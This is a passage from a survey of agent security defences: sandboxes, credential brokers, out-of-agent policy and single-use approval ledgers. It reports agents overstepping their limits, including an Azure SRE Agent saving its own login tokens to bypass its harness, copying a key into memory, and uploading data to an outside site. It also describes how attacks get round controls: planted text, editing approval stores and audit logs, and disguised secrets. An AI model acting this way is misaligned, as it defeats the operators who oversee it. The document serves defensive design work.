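| Attack category | Attacks | No defence | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Broker without the cell | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5 held) | 0 (5 held) |
| Program execution | 21 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2 held) | 0 (2 held) |
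| Files handed to outside programs | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5 held) | 0 (5 held) |
| Network | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1 held) | 2 (1 held) |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct action by the agent's process | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1 held) |
| Total | 74 | 74 | 66 | 56 | 12 (13 held) | 2 (14 held) |

The command sandbox stopped ten attacks that the allowlist missed, but none of the eight that handed a file to an outside program. The totals somewhat exaggerate the difference between the designs, since the simpler ones had no defence against the last three categories. Even without those 21 attacks, the command sandbox failed to stop 35 of 53, while the full system failed to stop 2. Both attacks that got past the full system sent a disguised secret to a permitted network address. The broker scans outgoing data for recognisable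 secrets, so changing a secret's form can defeat the scan.

When the broker ran without the cell to confine the agent's process, all ten direct attacks succeeded because the agent could go around the broker. The agent read a login key, edited the approval store to approve its own request and cut entries from the audit log. The broker's checks were the same as in the full system, but nothing forced the agent to use them, so the system did not meet Anderson's requirement that it always invoke the checker.

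Confining programs to the workspace was not enough either. When Commey removed only the path rules from the program sandbox, seven more attacks succeeded against sensitive files inside the workspace. The suite also recreated ten publicly disclosed incidents from 2025 and 2026. The allowlist alone stopped none of them, and adding the command sandbox stopped four. The full system blocked seven and held three for review.

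#### Usefulness and limits

The full system completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, such as editing files, running tests and making reviewed commits, and asked for approval eight times. It completed four of seven longer workflows, while the simpler configurations completed every operation and workflow. The ban on starting other programs and the protection of files that outside tools run caused most of the failures. One failed workflow was a build that needed a subprocess. The ban is a serious restriction because build tools routinely start other programs. The added delay was small, about 4 milliseconds for the simplest request.

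These tests assumed favorable reviewer behavior. Nobody approved the held requests in the attack tests, and a simulated reviewer approved every one in the usefulness tests. A real reviewer has to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, possibly while reading a persuasive explanation from the agent. Commey did not measure how accurately people do this or how quickly they tire of the prompts.

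The trusted part of the prototype is only 3,164 lines of code, excluding libraries, but it also depends on the macOS kernel and on Seatbelt. The study did not test how well Seatbelt resists escapes. Commey still found eight flaws in the prototype while building the attacks and reviewing the code. Seven of them involved confusing a name with the object it refers to. In one, the rules guarded the files in a protected directory but did not stop a program from giving that directory's name to another directory. The tested version fixes all eight. New aliases kept turning up as the attack suite was extended, so the 74 attacks do not cover every case.

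The tests were also limited to one small Python project and scripted requests, with no commercial agent connected to the system. The guarantees about files depend on nothing outside the system changing the workspace during a request, but a developer may well have the same project open in an editor. The broker refuses to start any program while any workspace file has more than one hard link, which rules out some ordinary repositories.

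The prototype runs only on macOS. A Linux version could use Landlock for the cell, but Landlock cannot exclude protected files from a writable workspace. Commey suggests giving programs a view of the workspace without those files, or adding a supervisor that decides on access as programs run, but has not built either.

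## Credentials the agent can use but cannot read

Making a key read-only does not protect it, because anyone who can read the key can copy it and use it elsewhere. The payment service must receive the payment key before it refunds the customer, but the key does not have to pass through the billing agent's sandbox. Even so, many agents run with their keys in environment variables or configuration files.

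### Keys in environment variables and files

An environment variable is a named value that a process receives when it starts and passes on to every program it launches, unless it removes the variable first. According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), an agent's commands can receive keys for cloud services and model providers because the harness removed nothing. Li and colleagues found that processes under the same account can often read each other's variables too.

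Storing credentials in files is no safer. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found keys in shell start-up files, in configuration files that every account could read, and in the workspace itself.

Credentials that an agent can read also tend to leak. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, searched 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials. They found 520 skills that exposed credentials, 83 of them malicious. Among the accidental problems, 73.5% were debugging messages that printed sensitive values. In an ordinary program, such a message might only appear on the developer's screen, but a harness adds it to the model's conversation.

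Agents also copy keys themselves. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft describes incidents with its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In one, the agent found a password or key in a customer's code, copied it into its investigation report, and saved it to memory with a reminder not to use it. People replacing old keys would not have thought to check the report or the agent's memory.

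Encrypted storage does not protect a key from the agent once the key is in the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to keep long-lived keys in a secrets manager, but warns that code written by the agent can still read any key the developer then injects into its environment.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker keeps the key outside the sandbox and adds it to requests on their way out. The usual sequence has five steps.

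1. The host puts a placeholder, a string with no value to the outside service, where a program expects the key.
2. The agent's program builds its request as usual, with the placeholder in the header, the part of a web request that normally carries the key.
3. The request reaches the broker, which decrypts it and checks the destination. Stricter brokers also check the action.
4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on over a new encrypted connection.
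5. The service's answer returns to the agent through the broker.

Existing programs usually need no changes. A stolen placeholder is useless outside the sandbox but still works inside it, so a malicious software package there could send requests through the broker. *Caging the Agents* accepts that an attacker who takes over the agent gains access to the broker but not the keys. The broker can then restrict the destination, size and rate of requests.

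Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, yet the researchers found no key in its environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request the code had prepared. Three websites that repeat back the requests they receive also returned no key, because the broker attached it only to requests for GitHub. All 16 checks gave the expected result. The test was small and did not cover redirects or a permitted service that an attacker had taken over.

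The broker becomes a valuable target. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) examines intermediaries that attach keys to requests for model providers. These intermediaries handle every prompt, response and tool call in plain text, and an agent cannot tell whether one of them has altered a response. The broker therefore also needs protection from the agent. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* describes hosting it so that an attacker with full control of the agent's virtual machine still cannot obtain the keys.

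### Four products compared

Docker's *Manage credentials* and OpenAI's guide to vaults describe brokers for the two companies' sandboxes. NVIDIA's *Providers* describes a similar approach in OpenShell, the company's sandbox software for agents. Microsoft limits each use of a key more tightly.

| Product | Where the real key stays | What the sandbox receives | Where the key can go |
|---|---|---|---|
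| Docker Sandboxes | The user's computer | A placeholder | Encrypted requests to a service's listed domains |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | The gateway that manages the sandboxes | A placeholder | Requests that the network policy permits and the proxy can decrypt |
| Azure SRE Agent | A service outside the sandbox | A handle for one tool call | One destination and operation, once |
| OpenAI-hosted sandbox | A vault outside the sandbox | A placeholder | Encrypted requests to exact host names |

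The last column matters most. OpenAI keeps one list of hosts the sandbox may contact and another of hosts that may receive a particular key. A sandbox can therefore download from a site without any risk that the broker will send it a GitHub token.

At the time of the roadmap in NVIDIA's *Providers v2*, OpenShell's rules limited which connections a sandbox could make but not which requests could receive a key. A provider profile, which describes one type of service, can allow some methods and paths and deny others. But a placeholder sent to another permitted host could presumably be replaced with the real key on the way.

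Microsoft's handles are meant to keep an agent from collecting its own credentials. During an early test, the Azure SRE Agent's GitHub token expired. The agent asked a researcher to complete a new login and saved the resulting tokens in its own files, bypassing the harness that was supposed to control its access. Microsoft now obtains and renews credentials outside the sandbox. A handle for one code repository does not work for another, and it expires after one request.

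The product documentation is less clear about how complete the separation is. Microsoft states that a separate service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, but also that tool code never handles tokens. If the token does enter the process, code running there could read it during the call.

The security of even a well-designed broker depends on its setup. Docker normally stores keys in the operating system's keychain, but on Linux machines without one it uses a file protected only by permissions. Users can also have Docker fetch a key by running a program on the host. If the agent can write to the directory containing that program, it can replace the program with code that runs outside the sandbox. Docker therefore starts the program from a fresh temporary directory and tells users to keep the program and its settings out of the agent's reach.

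OpenAI's vault placeholders work only in sandboxes that OpenAI hosts. For customers who run their own, OpenAI recommends an external broker. One key remains readable inside a customer-run sandbox, but it can only connect the sandbox to OpenAI's service. This is a sensible compromise when a key cannot stay outside the sandbox, because a thief could do little with it.

### Short-lived keys and services that keep the key

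A simpler approach is to give the agent a real key that permits only the current task and soon expires. Nothing has to intercept the agent's traffic, so this also works for connections that a broker cannot decrypt. However, a thief can use the key until it expires. Microsoft says one kind of Azure token usually lasts about an hour, and that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single incident.

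*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) combines short-lived keys with a broker that checks every tool call. When one agent delegates work to another, the second receives a token that carries the same permissions or fewer and works only for that agent. In the study's own scenarios, an ordinary agent system allowed all four attacks, including token theft and a compromised sub-agent, while the broker blocked them. The prototype has only about 160 lines of code, so the result shows that the checks can work but is only weak evidence about how a full product would perform.

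OpenShell can also combine the two approaches. Its gateway keeps the long-lived secret, uses it to obtain short-lived tokens, and inserts those into requests. According to NVIDIA's newer documentation, it can do the same with temporary keys for Amazon's cloud. If a service leaks such a token, an attacker can use it only until it expires, whereas somebody has to revoke a leaked long-lived key at the service that issued it. OpenAI warns that deleting a key from its vault neither revokes the key at that service nor stops a session already in progress.

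Placeholders fail when a program must use the key in a calculation, such as signing a request. OpenAI recommends keeping such a key in the developer's application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation. Docker does something similar for SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures from a key-holding program on the host but cannot copy the key, though Docker notes that any process in the sandbox can make these requests.

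A service that offers only one narrow operation restricts the agent more. The company could give the billing agent a refund tool that accepts a customer and an amount. The agent could not then use the payment key for anything else, such as redirecting the company's income. However, developers must write and maintain a tool for each operation.

| Arrangement | What a thief in the sandbox can copy | What the agent can still misuse |
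|---|---|---|
| Key in an environment variable | The key, which may work until someone revokes it | Everything the key permits |
| Short-lived key | A key that soon expires | Everything that key permits until then |
| Broker with a placeholder | A placeholder | Any request the broker accepts |
| Service that performs the operation | No key | The operation, with any details the service accepts |

### SUDP

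Yu, Geng and colleagues proposed the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) in *SUDP* (April 2026). It ties the use of a key to a user's approval of one exact operation. It is meant to let an agent cause an operation without gaining "reusable authority", the ability to cause more than one operation by holding a key or anything derived from it. A custodian acts as the broker and holds the key in encrypted storage.

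For the billing agent's refund, the protocol would work as follows.

1. The agent makes an ordinary request that contains a reference to the payment key. Software outside the agent's control turns the request into a standard description, *o*, which includes the customer, the amount, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses.
2. The custodian creates a random value, *r*, which works once and expires within minutes. It sends *o* and *r* to the employee's device.
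3. The device displays the operation. If the employee approves, a passkey, a login key that never leaves its secure hardware, signs the value β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)). Here H computes a digest, ‖ joins values together, and the label marks the signature's purpose. The same step produces a second key, which unlocks the custodian's storage.
4. The custodian marks *r* as used, recalculates β from the description it received, and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the customer or the amount, β differs and the check fails.
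5. The custodian unlocks the payment key, makes the refund and returns only the result.

The second key is the protocol's most useful addition. An ordinary broker can use its stored keys at any time, so an attacker who copies both its storage and the means to unlock it gets all the keys. SUDP's custodian cannot open its storage until the user approves something.

Yu and colleagues list seven security requirements and prove that SUDP meets six of them, including protecting the key if the agent is compromised or the custodian's storage is stolen. The seventh, protecting the custodian's memory while it uses the key, requires special hardware. They also rated nine other systems from public documentation. The credential brokers generally kept keys away from the agent but did not tie the use of those keys to an operation the user had approved. The delegation systems did more to record who had authorized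 what, but left the agent with authority it could reuse. Because the researchers used their own criteria, the comparison is better evidence of this difference between brokers and delegation systems than of which system is safest overall.

The proof also assumes that *o* contains every detail that affects what the service does. If the description left out the customer, the employee's signature would be valid for a refund to anyone.

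In a test with a simulated passkey, a complete request took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct one. These figures exclude the time a person takes to read and approve the request, which is the main delay in practice. SUDP therefore lets users sign standing grants for repeated low-risk requests, such as reading an inbox. The user no longer reviews each request made under a standing grant, so safety depends on how narrowly the grant describes the permitted operation.

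### Misusing a key without reading it

An agent that cannot read a key can still make harmful requests with it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent, which handles finance, without mentioning that the user permitted only reading. The payment tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can identify the caller but cannot check whether the user wanted the payment.

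An honest mistake can have the same effect. Microsoft told the Azure SRE Agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent relied on its memory of an earlier case and shut down a virtual machine anyway. The agent had valid access and contacted the right service.

Kenney and colleagues multiplied scores for likelihood and impact to estimate how much a broker reduces different risks. The risk from pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the risk from a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, but the difference makes sense because a hidden key has the same permissions as a visible one.

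The company can reduce those permissions at the service, such as by using separate keys for reading and writing. This limits the worst outcome, but an agent that is allowed to issue refunds can still issue a bad one. To catch bad refunds, either the broker needs a policy that examines the details of each request, or a person has to approve it. Microsoft currently lets its agent read freely, requires approval for every change and blocks deletions. It is also developing a separate guard that considers the operation, its target and the evidence for it, so that low-risk changes can proceed without a person's approval. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design.

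### Leaks through permitted services

A service can return the key to the agent, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. Restricting the key to approved hosts does not prevent this, because the response comes from an approved host. For its experimental custom secrets, Docker searches each response for the key it inserted and masks any match, including several common encodings. It can miss a key that has been transformed in other ways, such as by being split across separate fields, and it does not inspect WebSocket messages. OpenShell's broker leaves responses unchanged. A short-lived key is a useful second defence because a leaked copy soon stops working.

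Other secrets arrive as ordinary data. A cloud command may return a database password that the broker never held and therefore cannot search for. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before it reaches the model, but a filter can remove only the secrets it detects.

Stolen data can also leave through a permitted service. The Azure SRE Agent once sent a test image to a free text-recognition website because it had no tool for reading images. Allowing only approved destinations prevents this, but many approved services accept uploads. For example, Docker attaches a GitHub token to requests to Gist, where users publish pieces of text. Microsoft's handles are safer in this respect because a handle the agent requested for updating a repository does not work for a public gist.

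An attacker could also plant a key to their own account on a permitted service, so that the agent uploads data to that account. Docker's broker replaces the key header on encrypted requests for which it has a credential, which should defeat the simplest version of this attack. Scanning outgoing data also helps, but in Commey's tests a disguised secret got past the scanner. None of these measures gives complete protection, so developers should also keep data the agent does not need out of the sandbox.

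### A refund to the wrong customer

If the payment key is outside the sandbox, text planted in a customer's complaint cannot make the billing agent reveal it. The text could still cause the agent to request a $500 refund for a different customer. That request would go to the right service, use the right operation and stay within the limit. A short-lived key would work for this refund as well as for the correct one.

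The broker can catch the error by comparing the customer in the request with the one in the approval record. SUDP enforces the match if the employee has signed a grant for the correct customer. But if the agent proposes the wrong customer from the start and the employee does not notice, the custodian will make the refund.

A safer arrangement does not let the agent choose the customer. The employee creates the approval from the company's billing records, and the agent sends the broker only the approval number. The broker takes the customer and the amount from the approval record, so nothing the agent read in the complaint can change where the money goes.

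## Policy the agent cannot change

A broker needs a rule requiring approval for refunds before it can compare a refund with its approval record. The company's policy contains that rule and the $500 limit. If the billing agent can edit the policy, or make the payment by a route the policy does not cover, it can bypass the limit.

### Storing, deciding and enforcing

A policy system stores the rules, decides whether they allow a particular request, and enforces the decision by carrying out the request or blocking it. All three jobs belong outside the agent's trust domain. In the terminology of NIST, the US standards agency, the policy decision point computes the decision and the policy enforcement point enforces it.

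If the agent can write to the store, it can raise the limit to $5,000, and the other components, working as designed, will enforce the wrong limit. If the decision runs in the agent's own process, the agent can alter the code that applies the rules. It can also supply false facts, such as a claim that the head of finance made the request. And if the agent has another way to make the payment, it can still pay after the request is correctly refused.

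The agent can usually read the policy. Sapien, a policy system built mostly at Google (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, *Sapien*, 2026), shows the agent its rules so that it can take them into account when planning.

### A policy for the refund

If the refund tool lets the agent name the customer and the amount, the policy has to check both. It can still be short:

```
policy version 8
issue_refund:
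    amount     at most $500
    customer   the one named in the approval record
    approval   required, and not yet spent
read_billing_record:
    allow
anything else:
    refuse
```

Suppose approval 31 is for a $500 refund to customer 2206. The agent calls the refund tool with those details. The decision component finds the tool in the policy and checks the amount, the customer and the approval. All three pass, so the broker makes the payment.

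Suppose the agent calculates, before any payment, that the correct refund is $520 and requests that amount. The policy allows the tool and the customer but not the amount, so the broker sends nothing and returns the reason. The agent can report the problem to the employee. If it tries to raise the limit with another tool, the broker refuses the call under the policy's last line because no rule mentions that tool.

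The default refusal matters because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might try. Oswal and Cadeddu use such refusals to find gaps in a policy. Their system records each unknown kind of action, and an operator decides whether to write a rule for it. The system keeps one entry per kind because an agent could otherwise fill the log by retrying refused actions.

These rules work only if a call's arguments show what it will do, as they do for a refund but not for a tool that can run any program. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks tool calls against formal rules, therefore blocks calls to tools whose effects it cannot model, such as general shell commands. These calls made up 13% of those it stopped on one test suite.

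The billing agent has a single job, so the company can write its policy in advance. A general assistant needs different rights for each task. For example, it should be allowed to send money when the user asks for a refund, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. Sapien has a separate model write a policy for each task. That model normally sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in an email cannot influence the rules. However, if the user asks the agent to follow instructions stored elsewhere, such as an online to-do list, Sapien writes further rules from those instructions, and anyone who can edit them can affect the rules.

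### Changing the rules

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for organisations that run many agents, requires three people to loosen a policy. One person drafts the change that gives agents more rights, and two others must sign it. Either signer can tighten the rules alone and immediately, because an extra refusal creates no new security risk. At the billing company, one manager could cut the refund limit to $200, but raising it to $1,000 would take three people, and the agent could make neither change.

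A signature lets the decision component confirm who published a policy version before loading it. The agent must have no access to the signing key or to the list of keys the component trusts. As with a checkpoint, a valid signature does not show that a version is current. If version 7 allowed refunds of $5,000 and version 8 reduced the limit to $500, an agent that could restore an old copy of the policy store would regain the higher limit without forging a signature.

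The decision component therefore needs a minimum version number, stored where the agent cannot reset it, and must reject any policy with a lower number. If managers want the old rules back, they republish them unchanged as version 9. Lowering the minimum to 7 would also revive permissions that the company had since revoked.

Individual decisions can also become outdated. A broker might obtain permission for a payment under version 7 of the policy and make the payment after version 8 takes effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking the version again when the action takes effect. In tests reported in *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents that acted on a saved copy of the policy violated the current one in 120 of 240 evaluations. When the agents reread the policy and a gate checked the version before each action, there were no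 violations, although the gate also held back some actions that the current policy allowed.

Outdated rules can cause problems even without an attacker. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution that dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores. The agent kept applying the old policy because the new document was still waiting for a person's approval. Internal auditors noticed the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The revised design sends affected cases to a person until the new policy is approved.

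Operators also need to know which version of the policy is in force. The company gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) reports both the version an administrator has saved and the version it is enforcing. If an update fails to load, the gateway keeps the last working version, and it will not start without a valid one. This keeps the service running, but it could leave looser rules in force when an urgent tightening fails to load. Oswal and Cadeddu's system has a kill switch for such emergencies and checks it on every request. It also refuses all requests when the decision component is unreachable, so an outage of that component stops every agent that depends on it.

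A policy change can have unintended effects. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) runs stored test cases through a proposed policy and lists the requests it would newly allow, refuse or send for review. It also keeps the policy version used for each decision, so an auditor can judge an old decision, such as a refund, by the rules in force at the time.

### aiAuthZ

*AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes aiAuthZ, a gateway that stores the policy and makes the decisions on a separate host. The agent has no credentials for that host. The paper is a July 2026 preprint, and its sole author both built and tested the system.

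The gateway also verifies who sent each message. Each user has a secret key, and the user's software signs every message with it. The signature covers the user, the session, the message, the time and a single-use random number. The gateway rejects a message if the signature does not match, if the time is off by more than five minutes, or if the number has been used before. Every tool call must then refer to the latest verified message. The gateway does not accept planted text as a message from the owner, because the text lacks the owner's signature.

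For each call, the gateway checks whether the user's role permits the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable, and whether the user's workspace has reached a rate limit. Under its standard policy, the gateway refuses calls to any tool the policy does not mention.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing live agents. He ran each attack five times per model and counted even one dangerous call as a failure. Without the gateway, the 14 models that completed the test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused half. The fifteenth faced only four attacks and refused one. With the gateway, no attack succeeded against any model.

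That last result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the attacks ran under the name of someone other than the owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner. Kodathala acknowledges this and stresses that the outcome was the same for every model. It also did not depend on how much text the model had read. In a separate test, some models refused a harmful instruction in a short log but followed it in a longer one, and the gateway blocked all 12 resulting attempts.

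The signatures stopped attacks that the other checks missed. Of nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, the full system blocked all nine, and a version that checked only the tool and its arguments blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the owner was entitled to do, so a policy that didn't check who was asking had to allow the request from both or refuse it from both.

Signatures do not help when an agent follows planted text within the real user's session, as the billing agent would. Kodathala tested this case on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, with a rule that allowed payments only to known payees. Across two models, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from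 100% to 80% on both models.

Neither model had completed an attack without the gateway, so on these tasks the gateway reduced usefulness without lowering the measured attack success rate. The payee list caused the blocking, and any outside policy with the same list would have had the same effect. The refund policy avoids this particular loss of usefulness because it takes the customer from the approval record, where new and existing customers are equally acceptable.

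### Tools that bypass the gateway

The most serious problem appeared when Kodathala connected the gateway to two real harnesses and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. Commey's broker could also be bypassed when nothing confined the agent's process.

By default, aiAuthZ only decides whether to permit a call and leaves the harness to enforce the decision, so enforcement stays in the agent's trust domain. In an optional mode, the gateway carries out permitted calls itself, but the agent can still bypass it through the built-in tools unless the operator blocks that route.

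Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest.

- A program scans the harness's configuration and reports an error if overlapping tools are on. Operators need to run it regularly, because someone can switch the tools back on.
- The agent runs on a network whose only exit is the gateway, with none of the host's files attached.
- The gateway holds the keys and adds them only after allowing a call, so a built-in tool has no key to use.

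The last remedy protects services that require a key, but not local files that the agent can open without one. The operating system has to enforce the rule for those files. In *ActPlane* (2026), the kernel does this by attaching labels that follow an action's effects, whether the agent acted through a tool call, a script it wrote earlier or a file that looked harmless.

### The isolation assumption

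Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, specify what closing the other routes requires. In their system, the parties write an agreement in a formal language, and the agent must attach to each tool call a mathematical proof that the call respects it. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call itself. The researchers prove that even a hostile agent cannot break the agreement, provided several assumptions hold. One of these, the isolation assumption, has three parts and says that the agent affects the system only through requests the Airlock accepts and runs.

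1. Nothing else the agent does, through files, the network, shared memory or messages to other programs, changes the outside world, the recorded state or a tool that is running. This applies between calls as well as during them.
2. A running tool receives nothing from the agent except the call's input, which is fixed when the call starts.
3. What happens during the call depends only on the world, the recorded state, the tool's own internal state and that input. It does not depend on what the agent is computing.

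A leftover shell tool that can reach the payment service violates part 1. Part 2 rules out swapping a file after the check.

The assumption leads to a short result. Write *E*ᵅ(*i*, *s*, *s*′) if a tool called with input *i* in state *s* can reach state *s*′ while agent α is running, and *E*°(*i*, *s*, *s*′) if it can do so with no agent running. Under isolation,

*E*ᵅ(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⟹ *E*°(*i*, *s*, *s*′).

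The agent's presence adds no new possible outcomes to a tool call. Engineers can therefore study the tools once, without any agent, and apply the conclusions to every agent. These conditions don't require proofs, so they would also let a simple rule such as "at most $500" bind an agent.

Without isolation, an agent can overspend its budget even if the Airlock keeps a payment ledger. Suppose the Airlock records each payment's maximum cost before it instructs the payment service, so the recorded total never falls below the amount spent. If the agent can also pay directly, money leaves without an entry and the next check uses a total that is too low. If it can erase an entry, it can spend that part of the budget again. Including this direct access in the Airlock's model of each tool would not help, because the agent could then break the budget during any call. The Airlock could never accept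 a proof that a call was safe, and no work would get done.

Isolation is sufficient but not necessary. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an agent may keep direct access to a service if the rules already account for everything it could do there, without assuming it will behave well. Their theorem cannot be used to show that a particular container or virtual machine provides isolation, so whoever runs the system has to establish that separately.

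### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

A common objection to outside policies is that they apply to one call at a time, while the harm may come from several calls together. For example, a limit of $500 per refund does not by itself prevent ten refunds of $500. Kodathala lists this as an unsolved problem in aiAuthZ.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the violation.

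Limits on totals are the easiest to handle, because the rule can refer to the sum. Ciliberto and colleagues use the example of a €2,000 travel budget. If the ledger already records a total of *b* and the agent proposes a payment of up to *q*, the call must satisfy *b* + *q* ≤ 2,000. The agent can choose any amounts in any order within that limit. This works for anything the ledger records, but a sum can't be used to check what is in a file.

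Sapien's rules can also depend on the order of calls and on what earlier calls returned. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions. It can then send money only to a sender in the past week's transactions, and only in an amount that appears in them.

Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent and checking whether any permitted sequence of calls achieved the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, and a simple list of allowed tools ruled out 83–87%. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks where the attacks used tools the task itself needed. There Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks and the list ruled out 32%. The policies reduced the number of AgentDojo tasks completed by only one to five out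 of 97. On each benchmark, more than four-fifths of the remaining attacks depended on meaning, usually the content of a message or file the agent wrote, which fixed rules cannot check.

A monitor by Hossain and colleagues records which sources went into each file and assumes that a new file may contain material from everything the agent used to make it. It blocks an action if the combined effect would break the user's instructions, or if the record is too incomplete to tell. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

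People who review an agent's actions can approve many unsafe ones. In the same study, 80 volunteers reviewed proposed actions, and those who saw an ordinary approval prompt accepted 55% of the unsafe ones. Showing a full log of earlier steps reduced this to 32.5%, and showing a summary of the combined consequence reduced it to 24.2%, although the difference between those two results could be due to chance.

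All of these replies need an accurate history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked recorded agent runs against rules such as "a payment needs an earlier approval". The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks but also 29.3% of the runs with no attack. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type.

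Rules that checked where a detail had come from, such as the account to be paid, distinguished attacks from ordinary work more accurately. But one planted line of text defeated a simple version of this check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each detail to the lookup that produced it fixed this weakness. The history therefore needs to be protected from the agent too. If the company limits the billing agent's total refunds, the broker should keep its own total of the payments it has made, because the agent may be able to rewrite its transcript.

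## Approvals that can be spent only once

The refund policy allows a payment only if the approval is unspent, so the broker needs a lasting record of each spent approval, called a consumed receipt. The database that holds both approvals and receipts is often called a ledger.

The record of a payment needs as much protection as a key. Suppose one line of the ledger shows that an employee approved refund 31, and another shows that the broker has paid it. If the agent deletes the second line, the approval looks unspent and the broker will pay another $500. The agent can do this without forging anything, because the employee did approve the refund and any signature on the approval is still valid.

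A signature shows who issued an approval but not whether anyone has used it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse spent tokens with a simulated approval service. The service accepted the spent token in both attempts when it checked only the signature, but rejected every attempt when it kept a record of used tokens.

### One approval, two payments

The refund whose confirmation gets lost shows why the record must track approvals and not just tokens.

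1. The employee approves the refund.
2. The issuer, the component that turns approvals into single-use tokens, creates token A.
3. The broker accepts token A, marks it as used and pays $500.
4. The confirmation gets lost on its way back, so the agent sees a timeout and asks again.
5. The request matches a genuine approval, so the issuer creates token B.
6. The broker has no record of token B being used, so it pays another $500.

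The company has now paid $1,000, although the broker used each token only once. Xu and colleagues call this failure semantic replay. To measure how often agents cause it, they gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and changes to credentials, and made the outcome of each action uncertain. The agents made an equivalent second request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58.0% after a lost confirmation, 46.0% after a timeout, 31.0% after an ambiguous reply, and 24.0% after a restart or a handover to another agent. An issuer that tracked only tokens issued a new token for every repeated request.

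These rates show that a double payment can happen without an attacker. Retrying after a timeout is reasonable, so the system has to make it safe. Every run included an uncertain outcome, so the rates don't measure how often agents repeat payments in ordinary work.

### How CapLease counts uses

CapLease, which Xu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, limits how often an agent can use an approval, however many tokens the issuer creates for it. It identifies an authorization by three things:

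α = (σ, *e*, *b*).

Here σ is the action, including the user whose authority the agent is using, the operation, its full arguments and its target. The confirmation event *e* is one particular decision by a person, and the budget *b* is the number of times the action may happen, which is 1 for the refund.

The confirmation event distinguishes a retry from a second refund that the company owes. If the billing software overcharges the same customer by $500 again next month, the new refund is an identical action, but the employee must confirm it separately. The identity does not include the session or the agent doing the work, so restarting a session or delegating the job does not create a new right to pay. CapLease does use the session and agent to restrict who may use the approval.

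The ledger allows only one record for each combination of σ and *e*. When the agent asks again after a timeout, the issuer finds the existing record and does not add to the budget. This works only if the confirmation keeps the same identifier. If the approval screen resends the employee's click under a new identifier, the ledger records it as a second decision.

Each permitted use then passes through three states.

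- **Issued.** The use is available, and the employee can still withdraw it.
- **Prepared.** The broker has claimed the use and may have contacted the payment service. If several requests arrive at once, only one can make this change.
- **Committed.** The payment service has returned a receipt, and the ledger has checked it.

A crash in the prepared state leaves the outcome unknown. The broker therefore resumes the same payment with the same key, which CapLease calculates as

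*k* = H(ν ‖ *j* ‖ tool).

H computes a digest, ν is the number of the ledger record, *j* identifies which permitted use this is, and ‖ joins the values together. None of these changes between attempts, so *k* stays the same, and a payment service that has already received it can return its earlier result without paying again. *k* only labels a payment, unlike the secret payment key, which proves to the service who is asking.

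The design aims to keep three counts within the budget:

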